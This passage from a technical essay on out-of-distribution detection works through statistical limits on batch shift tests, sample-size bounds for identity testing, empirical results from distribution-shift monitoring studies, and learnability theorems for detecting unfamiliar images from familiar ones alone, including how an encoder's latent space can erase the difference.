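With 100 images, the bounds put the smallest error sum between 0.01 and 0.14, and the exact value is 0.047. Detection from 100 images seen through the leaky encoder is almost exactly as good as detection from one image seen in full, which also allowed 99% detection. If the encoder keeps only x₁, however, P and Q have identical latent distributions, for single images and for batches of any size. The overlap is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so adding images does not improve detection.

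The total variation distance for single images does not determine how large a batch has to be. Suppose that it is 0.01 in the latent space. If 1% of OOD latent vectors lie where ID vectors never occur and the rest follow P, 299 images bring the miss rate below 5% with no false alarms. If the difference is instead a slight shift of a Gaussian, an error sum of 5% takes about 24,500 images. (The lecture notes also give an error bound with n·TV in the exponent, which the Gaussian case rules out. Halving a small shift halves TV but quadruples the number of images needed, so the exponent should contain n·TV².)

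A batch test flags a batch without identifying which images are unfamiliar. It is also too slow for some uses, since a self-driving car can't wait for a hundred frames before it brakes. It loses power quickly if the batch mixes familiar and unfamiliar images. If only a tenth of the images are OOD, the average shifts by a tenth as much, so a test based on the average needs about a hundred times as many images.

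### The price of not knowing Q

Designers rarely know Q. In identity testing, the designer knows P and must decide whether the samples come from P or from some distribution at least ε away from it. The usual distance here is the sum of |qᵢ − pᵢ| over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance.

Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, settled the case where P is uniform over k outcomes. His test looks for coincidences, samples that share an outcome, as two people at a party may share a birthday. Coincidences are rarest when all outcomes are equally likely, so an excess of them is evidence against P. The test is reliable once n is well above

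$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and no test is reliable with far fewer samples.

For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100,000 samples, so at least nine outcomes in ten never appear. Estimating the whole distribution would take many more samples than there are outcomes. But the formula leaves out a constant factor that matters in practice. Suppose half the outcomes are 10% more likely under Q than under P and the other half 10% less likely. Among 100,000 samples, about 5,000 pairs of samples match under P and 5,050 under Q, and the standard deviation is about 71, so the excess is too small to notice. Paninski's lower bound implies that at this sample size, every test's two error rates add up to at least 0.34 against some Q of this kind. Counting matching pairs takes about 465,000 samples to bring both error rates down to 5%.

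A designer who knew which outcomes were more likely under Q could count how many samples fall among them. The share would be 50% under P and 55% under Q, and about 1,100 samples would give the same error rates. Not knowing Q therefore multiplies the number of samples required by more than 400, but detection remains possible.

An encoder can make the test impossible. In Paninski's hardest cases, the outcomes come in neighbouring pairs, with one member of each pair 10% more likely under Q than under P and the other 10% less likely. Suppose an encoder gives both members of each pair the same latent value. There are then 500,000 latent values, all equally likely under P and under every one of these Qs. No number of samples of the latent values is enough to tell Q from P, although 465,000 samples of the original outcomes were. Halving k in the formula would wrongly suggest that the test gets easier,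 because merging the pairs also reduces ε to zero.

For a P that isn't uniform, *Instance Optimal Learning* (2015) describes a later algorithm whose sample size depends explicitly on P and ε. Gregory and Paul Valiant found that it needs roughly (Σpᵢ^{2/3})^{3/2}/ε² samples, which equals √k/ε² when P is uniform and is smaller when P is concentrated on fewer outcomes. If the designer also has only samples from P, the problem becomes two-sample testing, and the worst-case number rises to the larger of k^{2/3}/ε^{4/3} and √k/ε². In the example, that is about 215,000 samples from each distribution, again up to a constant factor.

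The number of images required is impractically large for raw latent vectors. A vector of 512 float32 numbers has up to 2^16,384 values, and if P were uniform over them, a test with ε = 0.1 would need about 10^2,468 images. Rounding each latent number to "high" or "low" would still leave 2^512 outcomes and require about 10^79 images. Real latent vectors are much more concentrated. If they were spread evenly over a 43-dimensional surface, the highest estimate for ImageNet in the second section, and the designer cut each dimension in half, the test would have 2^43 cells and still need about 300 million images. Such a coarse grid would also hide most differences.

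### Power in a few directions

A usable test has to concentrate its power on some kinds of Q, which leaves it with less power against others. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that this holds for every test of a known P. In his basic model, the data are a Gaussian vector with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and Q shifts its mean. For a batch of n images, this vector can be √n times the average of their latent vectors, so a shift in the mean for each image becomes √n times as large.

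Let the test have a false-alarm rate α, and let gᵢ be the largest difference between its detection rate and α for shifts of up to K along direction i. For any set of perpendicular directions,

$$\sum_i g_i^2\;\le\;\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right).$$

The proof treats the test's verdict as a random variable that is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Its variance under P is at most α(1 − α). The gain gᵢ is the verdict's covariance with the likelihood ratio for a shift in direction i. The ratios for perpendicular directions are independent, so the verdict cannot be strongly correlated with many of them.

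With α = 5% and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.5. A test designed for one known direction detects 64% of shifts of size 2 along it. Each direction with a 50% detection rate accounts for (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.2, of the 2.5, so no test can reach that rate in more than 12 perpendicular directions. The latent space of ResNet-18 has 512. A test equally sensitive to all 512 can detect at most 12% of these shifts in each direction. The obvious choice for such a test, the squared length of the vector, detects about 6.5%, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate.

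Standard tests are also more sensitive to some alternatives than to others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers by the largest gap between their cumulative frequencies. Janssen reports that it is mostly sensitive to a shift in the median, and he advises statisticians to find out which alternatives their software is most sensitive to.

More data also removes this limit. Janssen's bound holds at every sample size, but only for shifts that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If the shift per image stays at 0.2, K is 2 for 100 images and 10 for 2,500. At 2,500 images, the bound allows full power in every direction, and even a test on the squared length detects the shift 89% of the time in each of the 512 directions. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, found that if a test must be equally sensitive in d directions, the smallest shift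 it can detect grows as d^(1/4). The required number of images therefore grows as √d, a square root like the one in Paninski's formula. In a direction that the encoder ignores, the shift is zero, so K stays at zero however many images are used.

### Tests on pixels and on reduced representations

Researchers who monitor deployed models use two-sample tests to compare a batch of new images with a reference set. A popular test, based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel function to measure how similar two images are and checks whether images are more similar within each set than between the two sets.

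In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show that the power of kernel and distance-based tests falls polynomially with the dimension against alternatives they consider fair. They trace the common belief that these tests cope well with raw high-dimensional data to unfair comparisons, in which every added dimension brings its own difference between P and Q and so makes the problem easier.

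*A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) summarises a related result by Yan and Zhang. With p dimensions, a kernel test mainly detects differences in means and covariances as long as the number of samples is well below p^{3/2}. That is about 58 million for a ResNet-18 input (150,528 numbers), 11,600 for its latent vector, and 181 for a vector of 32 numbers. The result gives a rate of growth rather than an exact threshold, but it suggests why testers first reduce images to shorter vectors.

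Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the comparison in *Failing Loudly*, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They altered the test sets in ten ways, including noise, rotations, adversarial changes and the removal of one class, and tried several representations. The table shows the share of shifts they detected with a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number in the representation.

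| Representation | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Trained autoencoder, 32 numbers | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder, 32 numbers | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Softmax probabilities, 10 numbers | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Part of the advantage of the ten probabilities comes from the correction for multiple tests. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each of ten tests can use a level of 0.5%, but each of the 3,072 tests on the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image must use a level of 0.0016%. This stricter level hurts raw pixels less as the batch grows. At 10,000 images, raw pixels do modestly better than the principal components and the trained autoencoder, as one would expect if those two had discarded useful information.

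The results for individual shifts, here with the softmax probabilities, give a rough way to tell the two limits apart.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

For the removed class, the detection rate keeps rising as images are added, so too few images had limited it. For weak noise, the rate does not rise between 1,000 and 10,000 images. Each figure covers 30 runs (two datasets, three shares of affected images and five random splits), so 10% means three detections, hardly more than the 5% false-alarm rate would produce. The classifier's outputs may not respond to weak noise, but a flat curve can't prove this, since a tiny difference might still show up with a million images.

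Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment's Kolmogorov–Smirnov and kernel tests in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

### A natural shift that the outputs miss

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the images can leave the distribution of latent vectors unchanged, but they speculate that this is exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary arranges it. Evidence from medical images suggests that a shift can leave the distribution almost unchanged even without an adversary.

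Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, changed the proportion of women among chest X-rays and ran two kinds of test for the change. A test on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected it in fewer than 5% of trials, no more than the expected false-alarm rate. A kernel test on the latent vectors of encoders trained without labels, reduced to 32 principal components, detected 85% of the changes on average with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. Both tests used the same images, so the classifier's outputs must have lost nearly all trace of the patient's sex.

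Latent vectors from networks trained with labels also did worse than those from networks trained without labels. On one of the X-ray datasets, neither the pneumonia classifier's own encoder nor one trained to classify ImageNet photographs revealed a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even in the largest batches. The pattern was similar for mammograms when the mix of scanners changed. With 250 examinations of four images each, the test on outputs detected 25% of the changes, while the tests on latent vectors from trained encoders detected at least 80%.

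The ranking reverses when the disease becomes more or less common. A classifier's outputs change directly with prevalence, whereas the tests on latent vectors detected fewer than half of these shifts on average, even with 1,000 images. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both tests and correct for the extra comparisons. With 1,000 images, the combination detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every type.

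### Better tests and larger samples

A better representation can reduce the number of images a test needs. Tian and colleagues compared real ImageNet photographs with images from StyleGAN-XL, an image generator. A kernel test that learned its own representation from part of the data detected the difference in 21% of trials with 200 images of each kind. When they first trained an autoencoder on all the images, without revealing which were real, the rate rose to 33%. With 800 images of each kind, the rate was 78% without the autoencoder and 89% with it. The autoencoder's advantage disappeared at 1,000 images, where both rates were 100%.

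A poorly chosen statistic can fail at every sample size, even if the latent vectors contain the difference. *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) describes a ring and a filled disc with the same mean, covariance and kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers. A monitor that tracks only these three quantities can't distinguish the two shapes, but a different test on the same points will. What a kernel test detects also depends on the kernel's width, the distance over which it treats two points as similar. In 26 measurements on text embeddings, the best width was typically about 1.1 times the size of the change. When an adversary optimised its changes against the mean, the covariance, the kurtosis and the neighbour distances, only a kernel test with a matching width still detected them. These are small experiments by a single researcher, but they fit Janssen's theorem, since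 choosing a width means choosing which changes to look for.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because a test will eventually flag differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this didn't harm the classifier. Constant alarms can also have other causes. On a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop, Pullu and colleagues found that separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised an alarm every time, even when the researchers had introduced no shift. They attribute this to how they drew the two samples rather than to the number of rows. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, and the sampling alone made their values differ between the two samples.

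## Can detection be learned from familiar images alone?

Collecting more ID images gives a more precise estimate of P but no information about Q. Many of the limits so far assume that the designer knows P exactly, and some assume that the designer also knows Q. In practice, the designer has a finite set of ID images and must build a detector for OOD images that nobody has collected yet. Whether any procedure can do this reliably depends mostly on which OOD distributions the detector must handle.

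### The learning problem

A learner is a procedure that takes n independent images from P and returns a rule, which accepts some images and flags the rest. It gets no images from Q. The rule then faces a mixture in which a share α of the images comes from Q and the rest from P. (α no longer stands for the false-alarm rate.) The risk of a rule h is the share of images it judges wrongly:

$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\,P(h\text{ flags }x)+\alpha\,Q(h\text{ accepts }x).$$

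Defining the problem requires choosing the set of rules that the learner may return, such as all those a given network can compute, and the family of pairs (P, Q) that may occur. The learner knows the family but not which pair it is facing.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if the learner's expected risk is never more than ε(n) above that of the best available rule. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair in the family and must shrink to zero as n grows. This is a demanding standard, because the best rule can depend on Q and α, and the learner knows neither. (Their full definition also requires the rule to sort ID images into classes. With a single class, only detection remains.)

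In their theorems, X is the input space, which for an image classifier is the set of all images. They call X the "feature space", which readers may misread because that term usually means the latent space in work on deep networks.

The problem resembles learning from positive examples only, an older problem that *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) credits to Natarajan (1987). The learner in that problem also receives examples of only one kind but has to judge both kinds correctly.

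### Overlap and the unknown share of OOD images

Suppose that the family contains one pair (P, Q), combined with every possible α. The learner's samples come from P alone, so the rule it returns cannot depend on α. If its average false-alarm rate is a and its average miss rate is b, its expected risk is (1 − α)a + αb, which is a straight line in α. To match the best rule at every α, the best risk must therefore follow a straight line too. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition:

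$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_0(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_1(h).$$

Here inf is the lowest value that the available rules reach or approach, R₀ is the false-alarm rate, and R₁ is the miss rate.

This condition fails when the two distributions overlap. In the first section's example, P is uniform on 0 to 2 and Q is uniform on 1 to 3. Accepting everything has no false alarms and flagging everything has no misses, so the right-hand side is zero for every α. But at α = 1/2, the best possible risk is 0.25 because the distributions overlap between 1 and 2. A learner's two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV, which is 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. As α approaches whichever of 0 or 1 gives that error full weight, the best risk goes to zero, but the learner's risk stays at 0.25 or more, however many ID images it has.

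Fang and colleagues illustrate the condition with a small network trained on ten squares in the plane, one per class, and with a wide strip of OOD points. When the strip covered part of the squares, the best risk formed a bent line when plotted, and the energy score's straight line did not match it with either 15,000 or 25,000 training points. When they moved the strip far away, the best risk formed a straight line.

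Their first impossibility theorem covers a family that contains every pair of distributions. Detection is then not learnable with any set of rules in which two rules disagree about at least one image. The short proof lets both P and Q always produce that image. The result is unsurprising, because no one expects to detect a Q identical to P. A more restrictive theorem applies to one ID class and rules based on a neural network. If α can take any value, a single overlapping pair makes detection unlearnable for the whole family.

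These results are due as much to not knowing α as to overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the designer knows α in advance. In the example with a known α of 1/2, the learner can match the best rule exactly and still have a risk of 25%, so learnable detection is not necessarily accurate. A rule that fails the learnability standard may still satisfy a designer who only wants a reasonable detection rate at 5% false alarms.

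In the 2024 journal version, Fang and colleagues prove separate theorems for the AUROC, which does not depend on α. If the family contains a single pair, overlap no longer prevents learning, because the learner can return the best score for that pair. Overlap becomes a problem when the family includes two OOD distributions that overlap P in different places. Their linear condition for the AUROC requires the best AUROC against a mixture of the two to equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each.

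For example, let P be uniform on 0 to 2 again, and let Q be uniform either on 1 to 3 or on −1 to 1. The best AUROC against each is 0.875, but achieving it requires ranking the upper half of P as more suspicious in the first case and the lower half in the second. An even mixture of the two possible Qs is uniform on −1 to 3, and the best AUROC against it is only 0.75. For any fixed score, the AUROC against the mixture is the average of its AUROCs against the two parts. So however many samples from P are available, every score has an AUROC of at most 0.75 against at least one of the two, which is 0.125 below what a designer who knew Q could achieve.

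### Disjoint supports are not enough

The next family contains only pairs whose supports do not touch, so perfect detection is possible in principle. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if the available rules are too simple. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of images that the rules can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. Detection is not learnable when this dimension is finite, provided that every image is flagged by at least one rule and that there is no limit to how many images a rule can accept. With labelled examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a learner succeeds.

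Suppose that each image is a single number and that each rule flags everything above some threshold. ID images are 1 or 3 with equal probability, and OOD images are always 2. The supports are disjoint, but any threshold that accepts 3 also accepts 2. A threshold can avoid false alarms by accepting everything or avoid misses by flagging everything, but every threshold makes errors on a mixture of ID and OOD images, so the linear condition fails. The general proof constructs a similar arrangement for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension. If some rule accepts many more images than that dimension, the rules cannot produce every split of those images, and the proof places P and Q on the two sides of a missing split.

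Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection remains unlearnable even when the learner may return any rule, which suggests that this failure comes from the absence of OOD images rather than from the rules. In their construction, P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 except for a tiny gap, and the missing probability is placed on the number 3. Q always produces the same number y inside the gap.

If the gap is one millionth wide and the learner draws 1,000 samples, then with 99.9% probability it receives exactly the samples it would have received without a gap, and so has no way to find y. Suppose it accepts a share v of the interval on average. Its false-alarm rate is then about 1 − v and, if y is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, its miss rate is v, so reducing one error rate increases the other.

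Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that no learner can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for every pair with disjoint supports. At α = 1/2 that is 25%. Their proof bounds the two kinds of error separately, and adding both for the same pair gives a higher floor. The average risk is about

$$(1-\alpha)(1-v)+\alpha v\;\ge\;\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha),$$

which is 50% at α = 1/2. A rule that ignores the samples and simply accepts everything (or flags everything, if α is above 1/2) does equally well. In the worst case, then, ID samples are worth nothing.

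The same construction refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that, whenever the rules are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning, detection is learnable if and only if the family is compatible. A family is compatible if, for each P, a single rule comes arbitrarily close to the best false-alarm rate for P and to the best miss rate for every Q that may accompany P. Consider rules that accept every number except one. Their VC dimension is 1, the lowest a useful set of rules can have, so they are simple enough for the conjecture to apply. If each gap has only one possible y, say its midpoint, then for each P one rule makes no errors, so the family is compatible, but the learner still cannot find y.

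(As Garov and Chaudhuri write the example, its rules accept only numbers between 0 and 1, so they flag the ID number 3, and each gap has many possible values of y, which breaks compatibility. With the two changes above, the refutation holds.)

A Q that always produces the same image is artificial, but the argument does not depend on it. Garov and Chaudhuri note that they can modify the construction so that both distributions have densities. The problem is hard because Q can be concentrated in a region too small for the samples to reveal.

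### What a finite set of images guarantees

There are only finitely many digital images of a given size, so it seems that detection could be learnable for them. Fang and colleagues prove that if the input space is finite and the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are disjoint, detection is learnable when the learner can choose from every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. Under mild conditions, having all these rules available is also necessary. For neural networks, they show that a sufficiently large fully connected network makes detection learnable if and only if the input space is finite. They regard this as theoretical support for the softmax and energy scores.

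The learner in the proof is less impressive than the theorem. It accepts a new image only if its distance to some training image is less than half the smallest distance between any two different images, so it accepts exact copies of training images and nothing else. It never misses an OOD image, because the supports are disjoint. Its false alarms are the ID images that it has not yet seen. An image with probability p is absent from n samples with a probability of at most e^(−pn), so it adds at most pe^(−pn) to the expected false-alarm rate, and this is never more than 1/(en). Summing over all |X| possible images gives

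$$\text{expected false-alarm rate}\;\le\;\frac{|X|}{e\,n}.$$

To bring this below 5%, n must be about 7.4 times the number of possible images, or 7.4 × 2^1,204,224 for 224 × 224 colour images. With any realistic n, the rule flags nearly every new photograph, because two photographs almost never match in all 150,528 numbers.

The requirement on the rules is just as extreme, because a network that can represent every split of 2^1,204,224 images needs about one bit per image, or 2^1,204,219 32-bit weights.

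A network of ordinary size falls under the impossibility theorems even though the set of images is finite. In the journal version, Fang and colleagues give a concrete threshold for the AUROC. Let d be the VC dimension of the comparisons "image x scores higher than image x′" that the network can make. If for every image the network has some setting that ranks it as the single most suspicious one, detection is not learnable for disjoint supports once the number of possible inputs reaches

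$$(28d+14)\,\ln(14d+7).$$

For d = 1 this is 128 inputs. Even if d were 10^100, it would be less than 10^104, whereas there are more than 10^362,507 digital images of this size. The finiteness condition helps only if the input space is small compared with what the model can memorise, so the theorem offers little support for scores computed by actual classifiers.

### Two ways to assume more

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results for more restricted families. One such family allows only finitely many ID distributions P. If the input space is also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the family is compatible, and the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The learner compares its samples with each candidate P, using the maximum mean discrepancy from the previous section, and returns the rule the designer stored for the closest one.

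They argue that this fits practice, where researchers have only a few ID datasets. But the stored rule must already work against every permitted Q. The samples only identify P, and all the detector's information about OOD images comes from the designer.

The other family relies on a reference distribution μ. The even mixture of P and Q must have a density between 1/b and b relative to μ, for some known b. Some available rule must make no errors, and the rules must be simple in a sense similar to having a finite VC dimension. The learner is given a set of images drawn from μ. Among the rules that accept all training images, it picks one that accepts as few of the images from μ as possible.

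A short calculation shows why this works. With enough training images, the chosen rule wrongly flags only a small share ε of P. Since P has a density of at least 2/b on its own territory, the wrongly flagged region has a μ-probability of at most bε/2. The chosen rule accepts no more of μ than the perfect rule does (apart from sampling error), so the region it wrongly accepts is no larger than the one it wrongly flags. Q has a density of at most 2b there, which limits the miss rate to

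$$2b\cdot\frac{b\varepsilon}{2}=b^2\varepsilon.$$

With b = 3 and 1% false alarms, the miss rate is at most 9%.

In effect, images from μ stand in for the missing OOD images. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) studies a learner that similarly has access to a reference distribution as well as positive examples. This distribution is "smooth" in relation to the real one, which roughly means that it gives non-negligible probability to regions where real inputs are common.

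For photographs, μ is hard to choose. If μ draws every pixel at random, it produces only noise, and b is enormous. A useful μ must produce images like those of P and Q at comparable rates, so the designer needs a collection of images that resembles the future OOD images.

### When the sample size depends on the data

Garov and Chaudhuri find more positive results by relaxing the definition from uniform to non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, a sample size fixed in advance must suffice for every pair in the family. A non-uniform learner can decide when to stop drawing samples based on what it has seen. It must stop eventually, and its rule must then be accurate with high probability, but no fixed number of samples has to suffice for all pairs.

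Their results for distributions in Euclidean space are as follows. "Bounded" means the support of P has a diameter below some known R.

| What the designer assumes | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports more than a known τ apart | Possible | Possible if bounded |
| Disjoint supports, and the density of P (or of Q) changes gradually | Possible | Possible if bounded |
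| Disjoint supports, and the support of P is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and P has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even if bounded |

The third row assumes Hölder continuity, which means that the density changes by at most C·r^γ over a distance r, for known constants C and γ. If Q satisfies this, its density must be low near the support of P, where it is zero. Small boxes around the training images therefore contain little of Q. If P satisfies it instead, P's density must be low near the support of Q, so the learner accepts only boxes that contain many training images. This row covers near-OOD detection because it allows the supports to be arbitrarily close together.

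In the convex case, the learner accepts the convex hull of the training samples, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull lies inside the support of P, so the learner never misses an OOD image. But it can raise many false alarms. If P puts 99% of its probability on the edge of a disc, the hull of any number of samples is a polygon inside the disc, and new samples from the edge almost surely fall outside it, so the false-alarm rate is at least 99%. If P has a density, it puts no probability exactly on the edge, and the hull eventually contains nearly all of P's probability. The number of samples this takes depends on how concentrated P is near the edge, so no fixed sample size is enough for every such P. Convexity is also implausible for raw images, since the average of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure.

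Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. They also note that their theorems, like those of Fang and colleagues, are about the worst pair in a family, while no adversary picks the datasets in a benchmark.

### Accepting everything near a training image

The learner in the second row of the table is the simplest and the most similar to detectors in use. It accepts a new image if at least one training image lies within a distance τ, and flags it otherwise.

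For example, suppose that P is uniform on 0 to 1, that τ = 0.2, and that the training samples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The learner accepts everything from −0.1 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 1.1. If every OOD number is more than 0.2 away from the interval from 0 to 1, then every OOD number is also more than 0.2 away from each training sample, so the learner flags them all, however many samples it has. The only errors are false alarms between 0.6 and 0.7, and they disappear once a training sample falls close enough.

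Garov and Chaudhuri count the samples by dividing the space into boxes. If images have M numbers, a cube with sides of length τ/√M has a diagonal of τ. A single training image in such a box is therefore enough for the learner to accept the whole box. The number B of boxes needed to cover the support of P is at most

$$B<\left(\frac{2\sqrt M\,R}{\tau}\right)^{M}.$$

A box that contains a share p of P stays empty with a probability of at most e^(−pn). The earlier calculation for single images now applies to boxes, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most B/(en). To keep it below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

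$$n\ge\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{B}{\delta}.$$

In two dimensions with R = 1 and τ = 0.1, B is below 800. About 5,900 samples then bring the expected false-alarm rate below 5%, and about 155,000 guarantee a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. B grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the formula gives no practical sample size for raw images.

The memorising learner for finite spaces is the same procedure with τ smaller than the distance between any two images. A larger τ lets the learner also classify a training image's neighbours as in-distribution, but only because the designer has ruled out OOD images among them.

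If the designer does not know R, the learner can estimate the region it has to cover. It draws (2/ε) ln(2/δ) images, which is 148 for ε = δ = 5%, and measures the distance from the first image to the farthest of the others. With probability at least 97.5%, a ball of that radius around the first image contains at least 97.5% of P. The learner then divides this ball into boxes and draws more images, how many depending on the number of boxes. This is non-uniform learning, because a widely scattered P requires more images.

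If R is unknown, no fixed sample size is enough. Suppose 3N points lie on a line at intervals of 2τ, with P uniform on 2N of them and Q uniform on the other N. After N samples, the learner has seen at most N of the ID points. At least N ID points and all N OOD points remain unseen, and the learner cannot tell them apart. Garov and Chaudhuri show that, however large N is, the expected risk for some arrangement is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2.

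The neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues gives the same rule as this learner when k = 1, the vectors are not scaled to length one, and everything beyond a threshold of τ is flagged. Fang and colleagues likewise note in the 2022 paper that the neighbour method succeeds when the supports are a fixed distance apart and the input space is closed and bounded.

But designers don't know τ, so they usually choose the threshold to get a certain false-alarm rate. The detector is guaranteed to miss nothing if this threshold is below the true gap, but not if it is above, and designers cannot tell which is the case from ID images alone.

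### From images to latent vectors

The theorems of Fang and colleagues and of Garov and Chaudhuri have consequences for how an encoder affects learnability. Neither group analyses this effect or states the conclusions below, which are derived from their results.

If the encoder f is fixed, a latent-only learner receives f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) and returns a detection rule for z. This is the same learning problem as in the input space, with P_z and Q_z replacing P and Q, so whether it can be solved depends on the family of possible pairs (P_z, Q_z).

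An encoder can turn a learnable problem into an unlearnable one. In the fourth section's example of three-number pixels, the encoder computes (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃), and the OOD pixels have x₃ = 0.6 where familiar ones have 0.5. The two supports are 0.1 apart, so the learner above works on full pixels with τ = 0.09. The square of familiar pixels has sides of 0.8 and can be covered by 169 boxes with diagonals of at most 0.09, so 1,250 samples keep the expected false-alarm rate below 5%, without any misses. But the latent distributions of familiar and OOD pixels are identical, so the false-alarm and miss rates of every latent-only learner add up to 1, however many samples it draws.

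If α is unknown, the linear condition fails for these latent distributions, so detection is unlearnable. If α is known, it is formally learnable again, because accepting everything (or flagging everything) matches the best latent-only rule. That rule is useless, so it is better to compare the learner with the best rule for full images. Let R*ₓ be the risk of that rule, R*_z the risk of the best latent-only rule, and R the learner's own risk:

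$$R=R^*_x+\left(R^*_z-R^*_x\right)+\left(R-R^*_z\right).$$

The first bracket is the loss due to the encoder, which no learner can reduce. The second is the loss that arises because the learner does not know Q and has limited samples. Only the part due to limited samples shrinks as the designer collects more ID images. A theorem that a latent problem is learnable guarantees that the second bracket goes to zero but does not bound the first.

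There is a simple condition under which the encoder does no such damage. Suppose that for some c > 0, every ID image x and every OOD image x′ satisfy

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\ge c\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the image supports are more than τ apart, the latent supports are more than cτ apart. A learner that accepts every latent vector within cτ of a training vector misses no OOD images, and its false alarms disappear as n grows.

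The condition doesn't restrict pairs of ID images, so an encoder may map all photographs of dogs to one vector without harming the guarantee, as long as no OOD image maps near that vector. But the condition must hold for every combination of an ID and an OOD image, so it isn't enough to separate each image from its own altered copy. An example is the encoder z = x_y + 0.001x_d from the third section, with x_d equal to 0 for ID images and 1 for OOD images, and x_y now varying continuously. An OOD image with x_y = 0.499 has the same latent vector as an ID image with x_y = 0.5, although the images are about 1 apart. Therefore c is zero, even though z depends on x_d.

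The size of c means little by itself, because multiplying every latent vector by ten also multiplies c by ten. Suppose that the encoder also stretches no distance by more than a factor L. The diameter of the latent support is then at most LR, and the number of boxes is below

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt K}{1}\cdot\frac{L}{c}\cdot\frac{R}{\tau}\right)^{K},$$

where K is the number of latent dimensions. What counts is the ratio L/c, which measures how unevenly the encoder treats distances. The exponent is now K instead of M, so an encoder that preserves the gap can also reduce the number of samples needed.

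No continuous encoder with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy the condition for all images, because every such encoder gives some pair of different images the same latent vector. These images can be far apart. In the second section, for example, ResNet-18 gives a mosaic and its photographic negative the same latent vector, apart from rounding. At least one patch is black in one image and white in the other, and a patch has about 98 pixels with three values each, so the two images are at least 17 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For any τ below 17, the family of all pairs more than τ apart therefore includes a pair that the encoder merges completely, in which P produces the mosaic and Q produces its negative.

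The condition can hold for a restricted set of images. Suppose that familiar pixels have x₁ and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, that OOD pixels have x₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, and that x₃ is 0.5 for both. The pixels never differ in x₃, so the encoder preserves the differences between them exactly. Then c = 1, and the encoder preserves the whole gap of 0.3. This is the same encoder that made detection impossible before, and only the distributions have changed.

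If natural images lie on thin surfaces, the projection theorems in the second section suggest that collisions between ID and OOD images are avoidable. But learning also requires one radius that is safe for the whole family of pairs (P, Q). If the supports are bounded and the encoder is continuous, each pair without collisions has some latent gap, though the size of the gap may differ between pairs. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, the designer is back to assuming only disjoint supports, the first row of the table.

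A weaker bound than the one with c would also be enough. If the distance between an ID and an OOD image is at most C times their latent distance raised to the power θ, then images more than τ apart have latent vectors more than (τ/C)^(1/θ) apart. With τ = 0.1, C = 1 and θ = 1/2, the latent vectors are more than 0.01 apart. The bound of Barański and colleagues has this form, but without a single C for all images, so it doesn't give a common radius either.

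Garov and Chaudhuri defend the assumption of a gap partly by saying that one generally occurs in the latent spaces of suitably trained networks. Designers can't verify this from ID images alone, because both τ and c depend on the OOD images. Ordinary classification training gives little reason to expect a gap when the OOD images differ from the ID images only in ways irrelevant to the classes, although other training methods can encourage an encoder to preserve distances.

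## How much do the latent vectors of real networks lose?

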